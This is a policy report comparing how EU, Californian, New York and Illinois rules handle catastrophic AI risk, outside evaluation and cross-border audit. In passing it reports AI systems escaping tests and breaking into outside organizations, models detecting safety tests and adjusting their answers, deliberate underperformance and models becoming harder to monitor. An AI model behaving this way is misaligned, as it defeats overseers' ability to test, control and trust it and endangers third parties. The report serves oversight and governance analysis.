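# Which national AI regimes cover existential risk and cross-border audit, and which do not

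## What catastrophic-risk coverage, independent evaluation and cross-border audit mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build nearly all of these models, and people use them almost everywhere. Since 2024 the European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules aimed at the worst harms such models might cause. Other governments have broader AI statutes, or guidance, or nothing beyond the promises that companies made at international summits.

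A regime covers catastrophic risk if it requires a company or government to plan for a catastrophe. It requires independent evaluation if someone outside the company must check the model or the company's conduct. It provides for cross-border audit if an authority in another country can make that check or rely on it. How much each provision counts depends on its legal status, since it may be in force, enacted with a later start date, pending as a bill, or only a voluntary promise.

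### Catastrophic and existential risk

American state law sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. The standard definition comes from California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and is included in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

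Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The U.S. Code (2022) defines it more narrowly, as the risk of extinction only, and separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would set back civilization worldwide. Both definitions come from a disaster-planning statute and place no duty on AI companies.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers extinction without mentioning it, because it sets a minimum number of casualties (more than 50) but no maximum. An AI system that evaded its developer's control and killed everyone would meet the definition, so a developer that must assess catastrophic risk must in principle assess that risk too.

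SB 53's coverage has gaps, though. The harm must take the form of deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident. If AI systems gradually and bloodlessly took over decisions that humans could never win back, that would be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, but on a plain reading of the law it might not be a catastrophic risk. A developer could also argue that extinction is too speculative to count as a "foreseeable and material" risk, and so doesn't need to be analyzed. And because the law makes tiers of severity optional, a company may plan for an incident with 60 casualties and nothing worse.

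The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and sets no casualty figure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, European and voluntary frameworks, found that the European approach also covers damage to infrastructure, rights and the environment. The EU and California both name loss of control, but the term can be defined broadly or narrowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts wrote with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, uses it to mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. California's definition is easier to meet because it requires only that one model escape the control of its developer or user and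 that enough harm follow.

### Plans by developers and plans by governments

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, judging and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. The plan must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model), and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. The company still chooses most of what the framework contains, so a cautious developer can be legally bound to do more than a careless one.

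A government emergency plan covers what happens after a framework has failed, including who shuts off which network, who warns the hospitals, and who has the authority to order a data center offline. Bengio and colleagues write that safeguards "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". The measures they list to help a society cope with such incidents include stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats.

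A disaster-planning law may cover AI only indirectly, as the American one does. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to Congress. The law's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it covers AI only under "emerging technologies". The first report was due in December 2023, with another required every ten years after that.

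A regime can require plans from companies without requiring them from government, or the reverse. California's SB 53 requires companies to plan and has the state's Office of Emergency Services collect and review their incident reports, but it doesn't require the office to plan for an AI emergency.

### What an outside check involves

People often use "audit" and "evaluation" as synonyms, which obscures how they differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organization behind it. An audit may draw on both, and ends in a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. In practice, outside checks on AI take four forms, which differ most in how much access the company has to give.

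Capability testing measures what a model could do without safeguards, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through work with a dangerous pathogen. Testers can learn something from black-box access, which means sending questions through the same interface that paying customers use. But a model that refuses to answer may still be capable of answering, so a serious test needs a version with the refusals removed. Testers also need access before release, called pre-deployment access, if their results are to affect the decision to release the model.

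Safeguard testing checks whether the protections hold. Testers want the version that the public will get, and they try to trick it. They learn more if they can switch individual filters on and off to see which layer failed.

In a compliance audit, the auditor may never test the model. They review the safety framework, release checklists and approval records, and interview staff. Illinois has enacted a law requiring such audits from 2028. METR points out that the auditor there will check whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. A company that follows a weak framework would therefore pass.

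Inspection of the company is the broadest form, covering internal models, security, computing records and how managers make decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue for it because developers run many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Testers might correctly clear the flagship while a riskier system goes unexamined. Finding that system takes gray-box access (some view of the internals, with logs and internal documents) or white-box access (everything, including weights and training data).

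The same authors grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on black-box access. The second takes months and adds internal documents and interviews across the company. The third is a multiyear engagement with white-box access and the authority to investigate anything. The highest would detect a company actively trying to deceive its auditors, which is the level of confidence a treaty between rivals would require. They judged the two upper levels not yet feasible. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

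A cross-border audit is any such check that an authority in one country carries out, or relies on, for a model or company in another. The British government's AI Security Institute has done this for years by agreement with American developers, and Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Black-box testing is easy to do across borders, since a tester in London can query a server in Oregon. Access to weights and internal records is harder to get, because they are trade secrets and, increasingly, matters of national security. Brundage and colleagues assume that competing governments will refuse each other deep access, and suggest independent auditors as go-betweens. Such auditors would need permission from both governments, and somebody would have to decide whose auditors to accept.

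### Compute thresholds and legal hooks

Most laws on frontier models cover only those above a compute threshold, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The American states use 10^26 and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California also counts compute used in later fine-tuning.

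Training compute is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. But it is a rough measure of danger, and it is getting rougher. Bengio and colleagues note that capability gains come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. Outsiders also struggle to check the figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training duration of several of their largest models, so researchers have to estimate. The EU partly addresses these problems by letting its AI Office include a model below the threshold or exempt one above it.

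A state also needs a connection that legally entitles it to make demands of a company based elsewhere. The EU relies mainly on its market. A developer that offers a sufficiently large model there comes under the AI Act wherever it trained the model. Illinois will similarly use a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file.

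Place of development gives a government the most power. The home government, meaning that of the country where the developer is based, can search offices, question staff, seize records and block others from using the developer's models. On June 12, 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign safety institute may therefore lose access quickly even if the company cooperates fully.

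The place of harm is the oldest basis for cross-border jurisdiction. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's records in Sydney, Australian law will generally apply, wherever the servers are. However, it applies only after the damage is done, and the evidence is usually abroad. Some laws therefore require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative, as the EU's does and, for larger companies, South Korea's. That gives the regulator someone to contact and, if necessary, penalize. The representative may hold documents but is unlikely to hold the model.

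None of these hooks alone lets officials enter a building in another country, because that requires the consent of that country's government. A state whose only leverage is access to its market can demand documents, levy fines and threaten to shut the company out. Whether this leads to anything like an inspection depends on how much the company wants to stay in that market.

### Where frontier development happens

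The hooks matter more because very few countries build frontier models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count relies on a hand-picked database, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but computing hardware is similarly concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise reported that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, though it noted that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers.

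Ownership of computing power is also concentrated, often in companies other than those that develop the models running on it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing power they use, so the company responsible for a model may not control the data center where it runs.

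In a hypothetical case built from ordinary arrangements, a company headquartered in San Francisco trains a model in the United Arab Emirates, in a data center owned by a Seattle cloud provider. It sends an early version to a testing contractor in London, then sells access to customers in Germany from servers in Ireland. A criminal in Brazil uses the model to attack a power company in Japan. California can demand the company's safety framework, the US federal government can restrict who sees the model, and the EU can close its market to it. The Emirates have a claim over the data center, Brazil over the suspect, and Japan over the damage. Britain has a claim over the contractor, which is bound by a confidentiality agreement. Of these seven authorities, only the two American ones can readily compel the developer itself to open its records.

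### The speed of capability and the speed of law

In their review, Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. They add that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that most risk management is still voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the review, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview on the day of publication, that AI is advancing much faster than the ability to manage its risks. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that interim updates to the review began in October 2025 because a yearly edition was too slow.

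Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it applies from January 1, 2027. Bengio and colleagues report that, at about the time she signed it, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which CSIS describes as able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. In early December 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the news service behind AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carried reports that OpenAI's models had beaten what was billed as the hardest British cybersecurity test. It also carried OpenAI's statement that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, outside evaluators learn little about how it behaves elsewhere.

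Some other laws have taken effect faster and others more slowly. California's law applied three months after it was signed. The EU enacted its AI Act in mid-2024, applied the duties on frontier developers about 14 months later, and gave its AI Office enforcement powers a year after that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that companies can build the largest AI data centers on empty land in less than two years.

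California acted quickly, but SB 53 largely requires what leading developers were already doing voluntarily. CSIS observes that state bills that would have required much more have failed. To keep up with the technology, SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks every year, and from January 2027 a state department must advise annually on whether definitions such as "frontier model" still fit. The advice goes to the legislature, which would have to pass another law to change the definitions.

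## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. Its rules on catastrophic risk are in a separate chapter, which binds companies that build general-purpose models. That chapter has applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026, and does so through its AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can comply.

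### Which models count

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Much heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The heavier duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument.

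The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of individual and business users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. A Scientific Panel of outside experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert, if a simple majority of the panel agrees, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an explainer by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. An alert can also lead to requests for information or an evaluation of the model.

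The Commission can change the threshold itself by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This is quicker than in California, where changing the threshold requires a new law.

The Act's obligations for model developers mostly don't apply to companies that adapt other people's models. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a company modifying a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing the safeguards from an openly published model takes far less compute.

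### Article 55 and the four named risks

Article 55 of the Act sets out the duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. A regulator could hardly audit a developer against such general wording, so the Code supplies the detail.

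The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes an attack or accident easier to bring about, or worse when it comes.
- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
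- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

The Code sets no minimum for casualties or damage, so a gradual, bloodless takeover, which California's definition might miss, would count as a loss of control. But the Code does not require companies to analyze extinction as a separate scenario. Each company builds its own risk scenarios and decides what level of risk is unacceptable. A signatory could therefore assess loss of control carefully but consider nothing worse than a rogue agent in a data center.

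Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, is in charge of enforcement. In October 2026 she said that industry warnings about human extinction could be part of the marketing, according to the Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch). She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. On October 9, the day of that report, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The panel's official page, the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, lists the agenda but no conclusions.

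All of these duties fall on companies, and no article of the Act requires the Commission or a member state to plan for a company's safeguards failing.

### One model under the Code

A Californian developer that has signed the Code and is training a successor to its flagship model must have a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. In the framework, the company sorts each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. It also states which tiers it would accept and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

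The framework must set out who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, identifies four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In a typical company, a board committee would oversee risk, the executives running research and products would own the risks they create, a chief risk officer would monitor those risks, and internal auditors would check that the arrangement works. The people in these roles must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

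The company runs lighter tests at points fixed in advance during training, and a full assessment before release. For each risk, it writes out how harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must try as hard as a realistic criminal would to draw out dangerous abilities, and must allow for the possibility that the model is deliberately underperforming. The company must secure the model against at least disloyal staff and outside thieves without state backing. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk.

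A company must send the AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model, covering the test results, the safeguards, the role of any outside evaluators and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report by that day and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't approve the report. The company can release the model as soon as it has sent the report, and officials read it afterward.

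Under the Code, the public sees less than the AI Office does. The Code requires published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas California makes large developers publish their frameworks.

After release, the company keeps watching how people use the model. It gives outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and updates the model report at least every six months for as long as the model is among its most capable. If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

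| What happened | First report due after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or basic rights, or to the environment or property | 15 days |

The duty applies once the company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The short deadlines matter across borders because the AI Office may hear from California about an incident before any authority in the affected member state notices it. But the office depends on the company to notice the incident and classify it correctly.

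### When a signatory may do without an outside evaluator

By default, the Code has qualified, independent outsiders test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own testing. The chapter allows two exceptions.

A company may skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the process and whose risks were acceptable. The new model must not introduce materially different risk scenarios or score higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, beyond a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known difference in design or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk. A more capable model should fail this comparison, so the exception mainly helps companies that are releasing minor updates or are behind the frontier.

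The other exception covers a company that looked for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. The company must have started its search early, and the chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. It must also count the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, adequate information security, and a willingness to protect trade secrets. Few organizations meet all of these conditions for risks such as biological weapons, so a company could use this exception in good faith.

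In both cases the company makes the judgment itself and justifies it in the model report. The AI Office can dispute the justification, but by then the model may be on sale.

Industry groups opposed even this much. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, argued during the drafting that compulsory outside assessment went beyond the Act. A recital gives that argument some support, since it describes "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, which seems to leave the choice open. But Article 55 requires evaluation with methods that reflect "the state of the art", and the drafters could reasonably treat outside testing as part of that. A company testing its own product before a launch deadline also has a reason to stop looking for problems once the results are good enough.

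The Commission has since leaned toward outside testing. Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that models have become so advanced that assessing them takes rare expertise and enough time. For that reason, she said, the Commission sent developers guidance on conducting external evaluations along with its first requests for information. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* does not describe what the guidance contains.

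### Who has signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Because the safety and security chapter is the one that covers catastrophic risk, xAI has made the same commitments on that risk as the companies that signed the full Code.

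Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by Article 55 and has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code may expect more questions. By not signing, Meta avoids being held to the Code's standard, which includes outside evaluation by default.

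Signing the Code has limited legal force. The Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking a commitment it made under the Code. It would have to show that the company breached the Act, and the broken commitment would be evidence of that.

### The Commission's powers, article by article

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and list the fines for wrong or incomplete answers.

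**Article 92**, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can do so to check compliance when the answers to an information request were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. Before asking for access, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

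The original article mentioned access through an ordinary software interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified what this could mean. The European Commission may demand the weights, the source code, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, which together amount to white-box access. It may ask for everything that the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators are testing.

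The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, either through an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. The panel's 60 members include Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other, over at least the previous 12 months. This may be awkward, because many of the people who know frontier models best have tested them under contract. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the final decision.

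Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and apparent evidence of a breach, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

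Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists the grounds, which include breaching the Act, ignoring or misleadingly answering an information request, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

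The Commission cannot enter a developer's offices under these articles. Its power to inspect premises and interview people applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, according to the lawyers' account published by Mondaq. The AI Office supervises such systems when the same company built both the product and the underlying model, as with a developer's own chatbot. An inspector looking into a chatbot might learn a good deal about the model behind it, but a visit to offices in San Francisco would still need American consent.

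### Companies, models and uses at the edge of the law

The Act clearly covers a company with no European office. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provision, which applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Giving a model away counts as placing it on the market.

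Enforcement is harder. If the company has no assets in Europe, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine, so its main threat is to close the European market to the company. That threat works well against a company selling subscriptions to millions of Europeans, but poorly against a developer that has published its weights for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

The Act has a large gap for models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a separate article exempts research and testing before release. A recital narrows the gap a little by treating a model as placed on the market if the company's internal use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. A developer using an unreleased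 model to automate its own research could argue that neither condition applies.

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into outside organizations, and the Commission has questioned both companies about the incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that, according to lawyers, the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act's reach. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that fits an escape poorly.

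The Commission has a better argument when a tested model later goes on sale. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main training run, so the duty to manage risk applies before release. Signatories of the Code have also promised to manage risk throughout development. But a model that never reaches the market may never come under the Act, however dangerous it is. California's law, by contrast, requires developers to address the risks of models they use only in-house.

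The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a contractor. The provider of a general-purpose model on public sale must meet its duties under the Act even if a defense ministry also buys the model, but a version built only for an intelligence agency is almost certainly exempt. Member states also keep their own powers over national security.

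### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for model developers. Mondaq gives August 29, which cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman on August 26 saying that the requests had already gone out. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend.

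More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen told TVN24 that about 10 of them, the developers of the most advanced models, got questions on safety, and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

The safety questions covered the security of models and data centers, external evaluation, and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how companies stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model. Constantin adds that it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also asked what access outside testers get and what the company does with their recommendations. The question about recommendations is a good one,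 because a company can satisfy the Code's default by hiring evaluators and then ignoring them.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with such a request about a model. Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mätzler notes that developers of systemic-risk models also got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

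*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized reports that the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, including about signs that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As of late November, the Commission was still gathering information, the stage before a formal investigation.

The AI Office has few people for the task. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build on others' models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that the EU's cybersecurity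 agency gives some support and that Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos.

The think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A white-box evaluation of one frontier model could occupy a large part of the present safety team for months. Outside experts would help, but staff would still have to choose and supervise them and understand their findings.

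### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2, 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. It also banned, from December 2, 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

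The delay did not change the rules for frontier models. Article 55 remained in force, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August. Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, but this extra time was already in the original Act.

The EU has postponed its rules on software that screens job applicants but is enforcing those on models that might help someone build a weapon. That is the right order for addressing catastrophic risk. Complaints about Europe "weakening the AI Act" therefore have little bearing on the part that concerns frontier models.

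### Too weak or too heavy

Critics who find the regime too weak object mainly that it depends on what companies say about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results itself, and to follow the first requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

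Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that pressed for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models, and to look at biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible warning.

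Meta objects that the Code imposes duties the legislators never agreed to. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules put European industry at a disadvantage. Some of the rules do overlap. The Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so OpenAI must now write risk assessments under two statutes that different teams enforce. A heavy fine on an American developer could also bring retaliation. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

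The cost argument is weak for systemic-risk models. The Commission sent its safety questions to about 10 companies. These companies spend enormous sums on each new model, and most had promised to write safety frameworks before the law required it. The argument is stronger for a smaller European developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP but is well behind the frontier. However, the Commission can exempt such a model, and the Code's exception for similarly safe models exempts it from outside testing.

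The criticism about verification is harder to answer. The Commission has the legal power to demand more access to a foreign company's model than almost any outside evaluator has had. To use that power, it would need more specialists than the AI Office employs and a willingness to quarrel with the US government. The power also applies only to models the Act covers, and the models that caused the most alarm in 2026 were still in testing.

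## California, New York and Illinois

Several of the largest AI developers are based in California, so its courts and officials can act directly against companies that the EU can pressure only through access to its market. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take most of their wording from SB 53 and take effect on January 1, 2027, though the Illinois law's most demanding duties start a year later.

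| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 6, 2026 | In force | Enacted, in force from January 1, 2027 | Enacted, in force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
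| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Annual compliance audit |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### Who has to comply

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its gaps and exclusions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The law therefore does not cover the US military's lawful use of a model, much as the AI Act does not cover military systems.

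The laws set two tiers of developer. Frontier developers are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a short transparency report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers are those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They have many more duties, including writing a safety framework.

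The revenue test oddly exempts a research company that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell. Such a company could train an extremely dangerous model without owing the state a framework. The main penalty clauses also cover only large developers, so if the company concealed an incident, it would break the law but the attorney general couldn't fine it under that law.

The laws probably cover between four and ten large frontier developers, though the exact number is uncertain. In July 2026, METR named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that the state laws and the AI Act govern. The 10 or so developers that received the European Commission's safety questions are a rough upper limit, since the EU's threshold is lower. The number of models is also uncertain. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted only three above the threshold in May: xAI's Grok 3 and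 Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That count was probably too low even then, because several leading developers no longer disclose how much computation they use, and companies have released more models since. If each developer has trained three or four models above the threshold, the laws cover at least a dozen models.

From 2027, New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements with them. California's law does not provide for such a list.

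### What large developers must write and report

A framework has to cover ten topics, from capability thresholds to cybersecurity, but none of the laws sets a minimum standard for any of them. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave RAISE its final wording, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company can weaken the promises in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

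With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The rules on internal use matter most for loss of control. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree. These summaries may be the only regular account that any government gets of an unreleased model that automates a company's own research. However, a company only has to summarize the assessments it has made, so it will have less to report if it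 does fewer of them.

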